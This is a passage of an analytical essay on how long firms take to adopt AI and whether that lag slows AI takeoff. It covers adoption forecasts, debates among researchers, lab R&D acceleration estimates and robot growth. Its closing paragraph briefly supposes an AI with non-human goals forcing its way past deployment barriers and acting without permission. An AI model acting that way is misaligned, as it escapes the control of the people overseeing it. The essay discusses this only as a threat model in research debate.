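The past cases fit these ranges only moderately well. Automated reading of handwritten addresses took nine years to reach half, well within the range for office work, but it had the advantage of a single owner. Electric motors took 37 years, which is within the factory range. The telephone network took 44 years, longer than the highest total for any of the four settings, and robots will take much longer than that if every plant is a potential user. Even technologies that succeed can therefore take longer than the upper ends of these ranges. The upper ends are also based on the assumption that people will do most of the selling and installing, as they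 did for every earlier technology.

If AI agents first did an office task convincingly in 2025, the middle estimate is that half of the relevant firms would reach routine use of AI for it in 2037. The full range is about 2030 to 2045.

### How this compares with published forecasts

Published estimates are often shorter, partly because they cover less of the time between a demonstrated capability and working automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of their release. That is close to the estimate of 1.25 to six years for software work. But the one-to-four-year range starts at a product's release and covers any use of an assistant, so automation should take somewhat longer.

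For medical AI, the report estimates a further lag of three to five years after a system matches human diagnostic accuracy in research. This covers regulatory approval, fitting the system into clinics and training doctors. It excludes the earlier work of reaching that accuracy and probably much of the later spread between hospitals, which is why the estimate of 10 to 34 years for regulated work is so much longer. The shorter figure is useful for estimating when a hospital group could have an approved tool, and the longer range for estimating when half of all hospitals will use one.

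The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a disagreement about whether the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for will close quickly. Some researchers expect firms to adopt AI faster once they see productivity gains and feel pressure from competitors. Others think organisations and regulators take years to adapt, however capable the technology is. The historical cases give some support to both views. Firms in Mansfield's studies moved sooner when they expected higher returns, but AT&T took decades to adopt automatic switching even though it knew this would save labour.

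Expert surveys offer little help because in most of them experts estimate when AI will be able to do something, not when people will use it. One exception, cited in the same report, is a forecast that the deployment of autonomous vehicles will still be limited in 2030. The range for regulated work is consistent with that forecast. Counted from the first solo passenger ride in 2015, the range has robotaxis reaching half of American metropolitan areas between 2025 and 2049, and 2025 has already passed.

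Even forecasts of capability have been unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It also lists problems with such surveys, including bias in who takes part and the effect of a question's wording on the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts, which should make it easier to tell real changes of mind from noise. A similar panel on adoption would be useful. American firms have forecast their own use of AI quite accurately, but only six months ahead.

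## Would more capable AI shorten its own lag?

More capable AI would probably shorten the lag, because it could do some of the work that now delays adoption, such as connecting software and learning how an office runs. It would help least where adoption depends on permission, since a better model still needs a licence or a customer's consent. The middle estimate of 12 years for ordinary office work is based on the assumption that people would do most of the selling and installing. Those who expect slow adoption think this will remain largely true, while their critics think adoption is slow mainly because the models aren't good enough yet.

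### The case that people and organisations set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that new methods, the products built on them and people's use of those products advance at different speeds. Their second is that adoption moves at the speed of people and organisations. Narayanan lists what slows it down: users' learning curves, safety, organisational change, and laws and norms. Their third premise, which matters most here, is that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*).

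One example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the cost of not modernising has become obvious. Better equipment has existed for decades, so missing capability can't be the reason. The same funding and coordination problems would delay more capable AI.

On this view, we can learn little about the speed of adoption from news about models. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their argument after a disappointing release, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. The economist Tyler Cowen also expects slow effects, and stresses in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that pessimism about the models isn't the reason.

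The two camps even read the same adoption figures differently. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months as a clear case of fast adoption, years ahead of Instagram and Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and that the important questions are how long people use a product and what for. (They use "deployment" for making a product available, which is much narrower than its meaning in "deployment lag".)

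Their latest statements keep the second premise but weaken the third. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They now want to study how to make such steps faster. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI automating the research that improves AI. This exception is hard to reconcile with the third premise, because if the limits lie outside AI, a self-improving AI should face them too.

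*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after their median date for human-level AI. The report treats the later date as including deployment, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence of how much wording affects the answers than of how long adoption takes.

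### The case that the models aren't good enough

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities", meaning an excuse for models that can't yet do most jobs. Borrowing an analogy from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants join a new economy immediately, so an AI with the same abilities could too.

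Patel thinks such an AI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of the company's other AI workers. Hiring a person is also risky because it is hard to tell who is good, whereas a company could start another copy of a system it had already vetted. Companies already hire people all the time, so they wouldn't need a new way of bringing in labour.

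Patel's other evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put the AI labs' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. (Three is closer, since OpenAI alone took in more than $10 billion in 2025.) Low revenue is weak evidence, because slow adoption would keep it just as low. Revenue also understates how much work AI does when AI is cheap. If a firm replaces an hour of work that cost $50 with $1 of computing, the AI company's revenue rises by only $1.

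The immigrant analogy works better for some jobs than for others. A programmer who moves to the United States with a work permit can start within days, but a foreign-trained doctor, however skilled, usually has to pass exams and repeat several years of supervised hospital training before practising alone. An immigrant can also sign a contract, hold a licence and be liable for negligence, none of which an AI system can currently do.

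Patel's claim is also conditional, because it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Patel defines as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs. In December 2025, Patel expected this within a decade or two. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still blames slow adoption so far on the models' weak ability to learn, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

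Part of the disagreement is about how to classify the same delay. Both sides think much of the knowledge needed for a job is specific to the company and hard for AI to acquire. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a barrier to adoption, since organisations don't write most of it down, while Patel counts it as a missing capability, since a new employee learns it anyway. If future models can learn on the job, this barrier, which Narayanan and Kapoor place outside the AI system, will turn out to have been a limitation of the models. Licensing and liability would still be external barriers, and Patel says much less about them.

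### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he described two fast exponentials, one for the models' capabilities and a second, lagging one for their spread through the economy. For example, he said that individual developers and start-ups adopt new features of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before large companies, which must put them through legal, security and compliance checks and then set them up for everyone.

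The start-up and the large company have access to the same model, so missing capability can't explain the delay between them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the delay lasts months rather than decades. Amodei also pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years. That growth started from almost nothing, and much of it came from programming, where adoption is easiest.

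Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say many AI chief executives think superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, linking to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. That is a little unfair to the essay, which lists slow experiments, clinical trials and human institutions as limits. It still forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

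Amodei's forecast for jobs is harder to reconcile with a gradual spread. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this unlikely because there are many steps between a new capability and its economic effects. Even the shortest estimate for ordinary office work, 5.5 years, is slightly longer than Amodei's window. That estimate covers only the time until half of firms routinely use AI for a given task, and eliminating half of entry-level white-collar jobs would require much more than that.

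### Could AI install itself?

AI already writes a lot of software, so it could presumably write the code that connects AI to a company's systems. In May 2026 Google had a few dozen agents build an operating system from one prompt, for $916.92 in model fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that simple operating systems are a common student project with plenty of public examples.

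A company that wants to connect AI to a 20-year-old order database has neither advantage. Nobody has written thousands of lines describing what the database contains and which of its errors the staff have learned to ignore. Writing that description may take longer than writing the code. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on recommendations for applying pesticide. It would be unlikely to do this if its models could handle the installation alone. Newer models can probably do more of this work, but they would also have to find out what the customer needs.

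Then somebody has to give the AI access. Costa cites research showing that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the login system companies use to control who can open what. An agent could write the missing code quickly, but a manager would still have to decide which customer records the agent may see and take responsibility if it reveals them to the wrong person.

Halving the time it takes to build and install a product would, by itself, cut the estimated total for office work only from 12 years to 11. Cheaper installation could matter much more, because it would make AI worth buying for smaller firms and so speed up its spread. For the bakery in Svanberg and colleagues' study, maintenance alone would cost far more than the vision system saved, so AI would have to maintain the system as well as write it.

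### Learning how one workplace works

AI can read a company's files more easily than it can learn the small tasks specific to one workplace. Patel describes a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image classification problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel argues that the task depends on how the particular laboratory prepares its slides, and that building a separate training process for each small task like this would not be worth the effort, whereas a person learns each one from a few corrections.

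Observing people at work could fill some of the gaps. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests paying enough people to let AI companies record them doing a task, then adding the recordings to the next model's training data. This could work well for tasks that are similar everywhere, such as processing an invoice, because one set of recordings would serve thousands of firms, but it would help much less with the biologist's slides.

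Patel expected AI labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, meaning that a model keeps learning while it works. Patel thought matching people at this could take another five to ten years, although the newer forecast of superintelligence by 2030 implies a shorter wait. If learning at a human level arrives, it should cut the lag more than better coding would, because a system that learned from corrections wouldn't need anyone to write down every rule in advance.

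Consent would then become a larger part of the delay. Staff may object to being recorded by a system that could replace them, and they can withhold what they know. Calls and emails also contain customers' private information, which a company may not be free to use for training. Much valuable knowledge is also a trade secret, a related problem that Second Thoughts credits to the original essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. A manufacturer might let a model learn its methods only if none of that learning could reach its competitors, which would limit how much the model could use what it learned from one manufacturer to help the next.

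### Copying a system that already works

A company has to train each new clerk, but it can run as many copies of a good AI system as it can pay for. Waymo's faster launches in its later cities are the best physical example so far. Even in Tampa, it needed nine months for work that can't be copied like software, such as getting vehicles into place and testing them on local streets.

In licensed professions, approval may take longer than installation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mention bans on AI-enabled legal advice, which apply to every copy of a system. Liability could even become harder to insure as copies multiply. An insurer can spread the risk of many doctors making separate mistakes, but if thousands of clinics use one model with a serious fault, all the claims may arrive together.

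Radiology shows how long people can stay in a job that AI seems able to do. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that the profession is instead projected to grow for decades, apparently not because of any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. But radiologists do more than read scans, and AI tools that do well in tests can do much worse in hospitals, so the growth could reflect some missing capability as well as rules and trust.

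### New firms instead of slow ones

AI may spread without incumbents changing if newcomers can replace them. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that self-improving AI won't speed up its own adoption in the same way. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account of how firms with new methods drive out old ones. A firm built around AI has no old procedures to rewrite or staff to retrain. Second Thoughts adds that some newcomers may ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws.

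This has already happened to the American homework-help company Chegg. In October 2025 it announced it would cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a fall in visitors from Google. Students could get answers directly from a chatbot, so it made little difference how quickly Chegg adopted AI itself. Waymo similarly carries passengers itself instead of waiting for taxi companies to buy its cars.

Even successful newcomers need time to grow. If AI-based firms have 0.1% of a market and double their share every year, they will need nine years to reach half of it. They would need just under six years if they tripled their share every year, or if they started from 1% and doubled it. In the middle estimate for office work, AI takes eight years to spread to half of firms, so displacement would shorten the lag only if the newcomers grew extremely fast or started with a sizeable share. If displacement halved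 those eight years, the total lag would fall from 12 years to eight.

Homework help was an unusually easy market to enter because students could switch in a minute, needed nobody's approval and lost little if an answer was wrong. A company choosing a new firm to run its payroll will want references and a contract that says who pays for mistakes. Large customers will also put an AI-based supplier through the same security and legal checks that slow their own use of AI. Newcomers need the same licences as incumbents in medicine and law, and a factory in manufacturing.

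### Telling the two explanations apart

Low use today fits both explanations. Suppose that a firm automates a task only if AI can do it reliably and the firm is ready to hand it over. If the two are independent, then

share automated = share AI can do × share of those that firms are ready to hand over

The table uses made-up numbers for two economies that look identical at first.

| | Capability is scarcer | Readiness is scarcer |
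|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do reliably | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those that firms are ready to hand over | 50% | 20% |
| Tasks automated today | 10% | 10% |
| After a new model raises the first figure by 10 points | 15% | 12% |
| After reorganisation raises the second figure by 10 points instead | 12% | 15% |

A survey would show 10% in both economies, but the two would respond differently if only one thing changed. The most useful observation would be whether automation jumps within weeks of a better model's release in firms that changed nothing else. The reverse test would be to follow firms that keep the same model for two years. If they automate much more by the end, learning and reorganisation must have been holding them back.

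Costa gives a different argument that organisations are the obstacle. The best models are now available to any firm that can pay, so differences in results must come from differences between firms. That may well explain why results vary, but it doesn't explain why they are poor on average. If every pupil in a class has the same poor textbook, their marks will differ because the pupils do, but a better book could still raise every mark. So the MIT finding that Costa cites, that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profits, could reflect weak models, weak organisations or both.

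The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 came close to a natural experiment. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, but users had to select them. GPT-5 started choosing automatically when to think. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that daily use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that fewer than 1% of users selected thinking models on a given day before the release, but by Altman's figures this was true only of free users, who also had limited access to these models.

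Most people had left a more capable model unused, but a product update removed much of the obstacle within days. This suggests that capability isn't the only thing missing, and that the other obstacles need not last for decades. But these were individuals choosing how to use a chatbot, and a software update won't remove a company's approval process.

Chatterji and colleagues found a simultaneous speed-up among new and long-standing ChatGPT Enterprise customers, which points more towards capability. The evidence from the AI labs is stronger still. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26% in August, according to company figures that Patel cites. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

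These labs face almost none of the usual barriers. Their staff build the tools, own the code and need no outside licence to use it, so capability was probably their main limit. But the labs were also improving their tools and procedures during those months, so the effect of capability can't be isolated even here. Spending on agents also measures use rather than finished work.

In American Medical Association surveys, the share of doctors using any AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, but the share using it to help with diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12%. Doctors quickly adopted AI for tasks such as transcribing notes, but hardly at all for tasks where a mistake could injure a patient. Liability and professional codes are likely reasons. Diagnosis also requires a more reliable model than transcription does, and these surveys predate current models.

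A cleaner test could use companies whose software already sends work to a model, because they can switch to a new model by changing little more than its name. OpenAI and Anthropic could compare the companies that switch in the first month with similar ones that keep the old model. They would need to count tasks completed without anyone checking them, rather than tokens used.

Reliability thresholds make the result harder to interpret. If paying suppliers requires 99.5% accuracy, a release that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% may lead to no new automation, even if capability is the only thing missing. The lack of a jump in automation after one release would therefore prove little. Narayanan and Kapoor would have much stronger evidence if a model had clearly passed the threshold and firms still left the task to people a year later.

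## Does the lag mean that takeoff will be slow?

Deployment lag will probably slow AI's effects on the economy much more than it slows improvement in AI's abilities. It slows that improvement only if developers depend on wide use of AI for money, data or hardware. A few laboratories do much of the work of improving AI. They can use a new model almost at once, and AI already seems to be speeding up that work. Robots, chip factories and power stations take longer to build, so the lag matters more for the physical economy.

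### Growing abilities and growing effects

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a "compute-centric" model of takeoff, in which AI's abilities depend on how much computing goes into training and how efficiently the algorithms use it. Davidson distinguished capability takeoff (how fast AI's abilities grow) from impact takeoff (how fast its effects on the world grow). He measured capability takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, to AI that could readily do all of them.

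This measure excludes most of the deployment lag because it counts the tasks that AI "could readily" do. AI counts as able to do a task if firms could profitably fit it into their work within about a year of making that a priority, even if no firm has tried. Capability takeoff could therefore last one year even if firms took ten years to catch up.

Davidson put the chance of a capability takeoff shorter than one year at about 25%, shorter than three years at 50%, and shorter than ten years at 80%. He assumed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need an enormous training run. When he assumed a run 100,000 times smaller, the chances rose to 40%, 70% and 90%.

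He expected deployment to take longer, guessing that AI would need about ten years to go from being used in 20% of economic tasks to being used in more than 95%, because of the usual lags, resistance from workers and caution about handing over decisions. But he expected laboratories to use AI in their own research almost as soon as it could help. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, he thought it would be making AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, this feedback shortened capability takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

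### From a long lag to a slow takeoff

The argument that a long lag means a slow capability takeoff needs three premises:

1. AI progress will speed up greatly only when AI is at work across the economy.
2. Putting AI to work across the economy takes years.
3. AI progress depends on the revenue, data or hardware that deployment brings.

There is good evidence that deployment takes years. Even the shortest estimate for ordinary office work was 5.5 years, and most of the historical cases took decades. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the dispute over how fast AI spreads as separate from the dispute over how fast its capabilities improve, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

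It is much less clear that AI progress can speed up only after the rest of the economy adopts AI. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to improve faster around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Very few firms had handed whole tasks to AI by then, so at least some acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics, is possible without wide deployment.

Developers need revenue, but AI can earn them a lot of it while doing a small share of the economy's work. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, he put yearly spending at about $100 billion on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. If firms realised 2% of the $10 trillion and paid half of that to AI developers, the developers would receive $100 billion a year.

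Investors can also pay for research before the revenue arrives. They won't do so forever, and several years of disappointing sales could lead them to cut spending on training. This is probably the most realistic way for slow adoption to slow down AI progress.

Developers need data from customers more for some tasks than for others. They can train a model without customers on programming and mathematics problems whose answers software can check. They can't use this method to teach it how a particular hospital handles its records, and robots need experience of real objects and places. Slow deployment could therefore hold back AI's abilities in hospitals and factories while AI kept getting better at programming.

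Developers also need hardware, and the argument from lag is strongest there because hardware comes from the physical economy. Developers can buy more chips before every office uses AI, but chip production may not speed up much until AI and robots help build the factories and power supplies.

### What a constant lag does to the curve

Even a long lag doesn't flatten the curve of deployed ability if the lag stays the same length. Suppose that the ability of the best models doubles every *d* months and that workplaces use what was the best *L* months ago. Then

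deployed ability = frontier ability / 2^(L/d)

Because *L* and *d* are constant, deployed ability is always the same fraction of frontier ability and doubles just as often. On a logarithmic chart, the two are parallel lines.

On METR's trend, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. A lag of 24 months is 6.7 doublings, so the frontier is about 100 times ahead of what is in use. The same lag leaves a much smaller gap when progress is slower:

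| Lag | Gap if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 11 times | 4 times |
| 60 months | 100,000 times | 380 times | 32 times |

With the best models able to do 27-hour tasks, a 100-fold gap would mean that workplaces were using AI suited to 16-minute tasks. The actual gap is smaller because AI was improving more slowly two years ago. On METR's figures, a firm that was 20 months behind in November 2026 was behind by a factor of about 27, compared with 47 if task length had doubled every 3.6 months throughout. These ratios compare task lengths, and a model that can do tasks 100 times as long isn't necessarily 100 times as useful.

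Deployed ability would grow more slowly if the lag kept getting longer. If the lag grew by half a month every month, deployed ability would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. The lag could lengthen like this if firms automated the easy tasks first and then moved on to those that need licences or rebuilt factories. If it grew by a full month every month, deployed ability would stop growing. If it instead shrank by half a month every month, deployed ability would double every 2.4 months until it caught up with the frontier.

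A long lag could also make AI's effects more abrupt. Davidson points out that firms usually need years to reorganise their work around partial automation. If AI went in three years from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, many firms would still be reorganising for the weaker systems when the stronger ones arrived. Some might skip partial automation and hand over most of a job at once.

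### Whose use of AI drives progress?

The calculation changes if AI has to be in use before it can contribute to further progress. A simple way to represent this is

growth in frontier ability = k × ability in use *L* months ago

with *k* chosen so that ability would double every 3.6 months if there were no lag. With a 24-month lag, frontier ability would double only every 13 months. With a one-month lag it would double every 4.2 months, hardly slower than with no lag at all.

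A long deployment lag would slow AI progress a great deal if that progress depended on use across the economy. The main objection to this argument for a slow takeoff is that AI research happens inside laboratories, where the lag is shortest. Researchers there face few of the usual barriers and can use a model before its public release.

The best evidence on how much this helps comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.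 It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers.

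The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included alongside public ones.

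### How much faster must the researchers be working?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works this out in four steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence.

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing for training. If each normally contributes half and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
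- Researchers need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and the computing doesn't increase, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. That makes it four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. This raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times.
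- Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to this estimate.

The last two figures agree, which is encouraging, but both are rough. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and the calculated figure depends on the assumption that computing power for experiments didn't increase.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges that assumption. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing, since they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

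software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling both labour and computing doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic, not 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but training compute doesn't include the computing used for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their computing, which would help to settle how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

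Even on Tadepalli's account, AI is probably making a real difference to research at Anthropic. The speed-up there may already be in the range that Davidson expected once AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, even though only about 2% of American firms had replaced any task with AI in early 2026. AI laboratories can therefore be far ahead of the rest of the economy in using AI.

### The forecasts of November 2026

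METR's report led the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, to shorten its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given this speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

Their main forecast concerns a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if the humans were the best in the world. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

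| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| AI's growing contribution to software research for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
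| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Several use Anthropic's figures, and METR's report strongly influenced the overall forecast, so an error in that report would affect several rows. If Tadepalli is right about research computing, for example, the speed-up from AI is smaller than 1.7.

The group's forecasts have also changed quickly, and could change again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the group later revised to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter. But by November, the group estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.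 Progress could be behind the scenario while the speed-up is ahead of it, because the first measures how far AI has come and the second measures how much AI is speeding up research.

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not when it will be deployed. If AI could do any office job in 2027, offices would still take time to adopt it, though probably less than the middle estimate of 12 years.

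### Computing, experiments, power and money

The feedback inside laboratories can lead to a very fast takeoff only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose that AI helps with the research and that its ability first takes 12 months to double. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 20% more time, because the remaining ideas are harder to find, ten doublings take about 26 years, and progress slows despite AI's help.

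Experiments could slow later doublings. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a faster team can write and debug its code in hours instead of days, but still needs time on a computing cluster to test whether an idea works. Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and 100 times as much labour makes it less than 13 times as fast.

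That formula may overstate the speedup, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for a lack of computing. If experiments take up 30% of a research project's time and nothing can shorten them, even instant thinking and coding would make the project only about 3.3 times as fast. But better researchers might get the same information from fewer or smaller experiments, which would reduce the time spent on experiments and raise that limit.

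Laboratories can buy more chips, but several kinds of growth in computing can't go on for long. Davidson noted that training runs had grown partly by using a larger share of the world's chips. If AI training used 10% of them, the share would reach 80% after only three doublings. After that, more computing would require more chip factories, which depend on a very complex supply chain. New data centres also need power stations and connections to the grid.

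Money limits all of these, and it would become scarcer if slow deployment led to disappointing sales. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, leaving aside any help from AI.

These limits make it unlikely that research could keep speeding up indefinitely on today's hardware. They are much weaker evidence against a few years of very fast progress, because laboratories already have a great deal of computing power and can shift more of it to research. If AI is close to human ability when a feedback loop begins, the loop needs to last only a year or two to take AI well past that level.

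### The physical economy

AI can write software in seconds, but a factory needs land, steel and machines. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how very capable AI might speed up physical production anyway. They expect three overlapping stages:

- **AI directs human workers.** People with little training follow detailed instructions from AI. Davidson and Hadshar think this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.
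- **Robots build robots.** Once AI and robots can do all the work in robot factories and their supply chains, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year with current physical technology.
- **Very small machines build copies of themselves.** These could eventually double in days or weeks.

The first stage matters to the argument about lag because it doesn't need robots. A factory could use AI's advice through a headset or a phone, without paying for fixtures and safety fences. But a tenfold rise is far beyond historical experience. Factories that rearranged their machines around electric motors often reported gains of 20–30%, and decades passed before most factories had done it.

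The second stage can start only when robots can do nearly all the jobs needed to make more robots. They can't yet do many of those jobs well. The stage also requires mining, power generation and the supply of materials to grow as fast as the number of robots.

A simple sum shows how much depends on the rate of growth. There were 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. The time needed to reach 100 million is ln(20) / ln(1 + growth rate):

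| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | World growth in 2025 | 35 |
| 26% | China, 2021–24 | 13 |
| 47% | Six large countries, 1974–85 | 8 |
| 100% | Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories | 4.3 |

One hundred million robots would be about one for every four of today's manufacturing workers, roughly twice South Korea's current ratio of robots to workers. At 47% growth, factories would have to add 32 million robots in the final year, more than 50 times as many as they installed in 2025. Repeating the growth of the 1970s and 1980s from today's much larger base would require people to make and install robots very differently.

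In GATE (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, investment pays for computing, more computing lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Growth can rise far above historical rates once AI is able to do a large share of tasks. Investors in the model foresee this growth and spend before it arrives, so AI progress doesn't have to wait for revenue. But the basic version has no separate delay for licences, retraining or redesigning workplaces, so it is better evidence of how capable AI could affect growth than of when firms will adopt it.

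The tasks in GATE also complement one another, so the tasks AI can't do limit how much automating the others raises output. Suppose that half of all work is cognitive and half is physical, and that every product needs both in fixed proportions. If AI did all the cognitive work at no cost, and the people who used to do it moved into physical jobs, output would only double. Spread over ten years, that is about 7% growth a year. AI could raise growth further by inventing better machines, but firms would still have to build and install them.

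Slow deployment is good evidence against a sudden jump in physical output over the next few years. It doesn't rule out a very fast expansion later, because robots that can build and install other robots would remove some of the main causes of the lag.

### Would the economy speed up first?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a well-known test of takeoff speed in a 2018 essay. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

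Christiano expected this slow takeoff because AI slightly worse than the first transformative system should already be very useful. Many people would try to make money from it, and the economy would visibly accelerate before AI became vastly more capable than people.

In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AI could become dangerously powerful before it had much effect on economic output. He thought regulation and slow institutions could keep useful systems out of large parts of the economy until an AI was capable enough to act without permission. Davidson expected impact takeoff to be slower than capability takeoff if AI shares human goals, but faster if it doesn't, because an AI with other goals could force its way past barriers to deployment.

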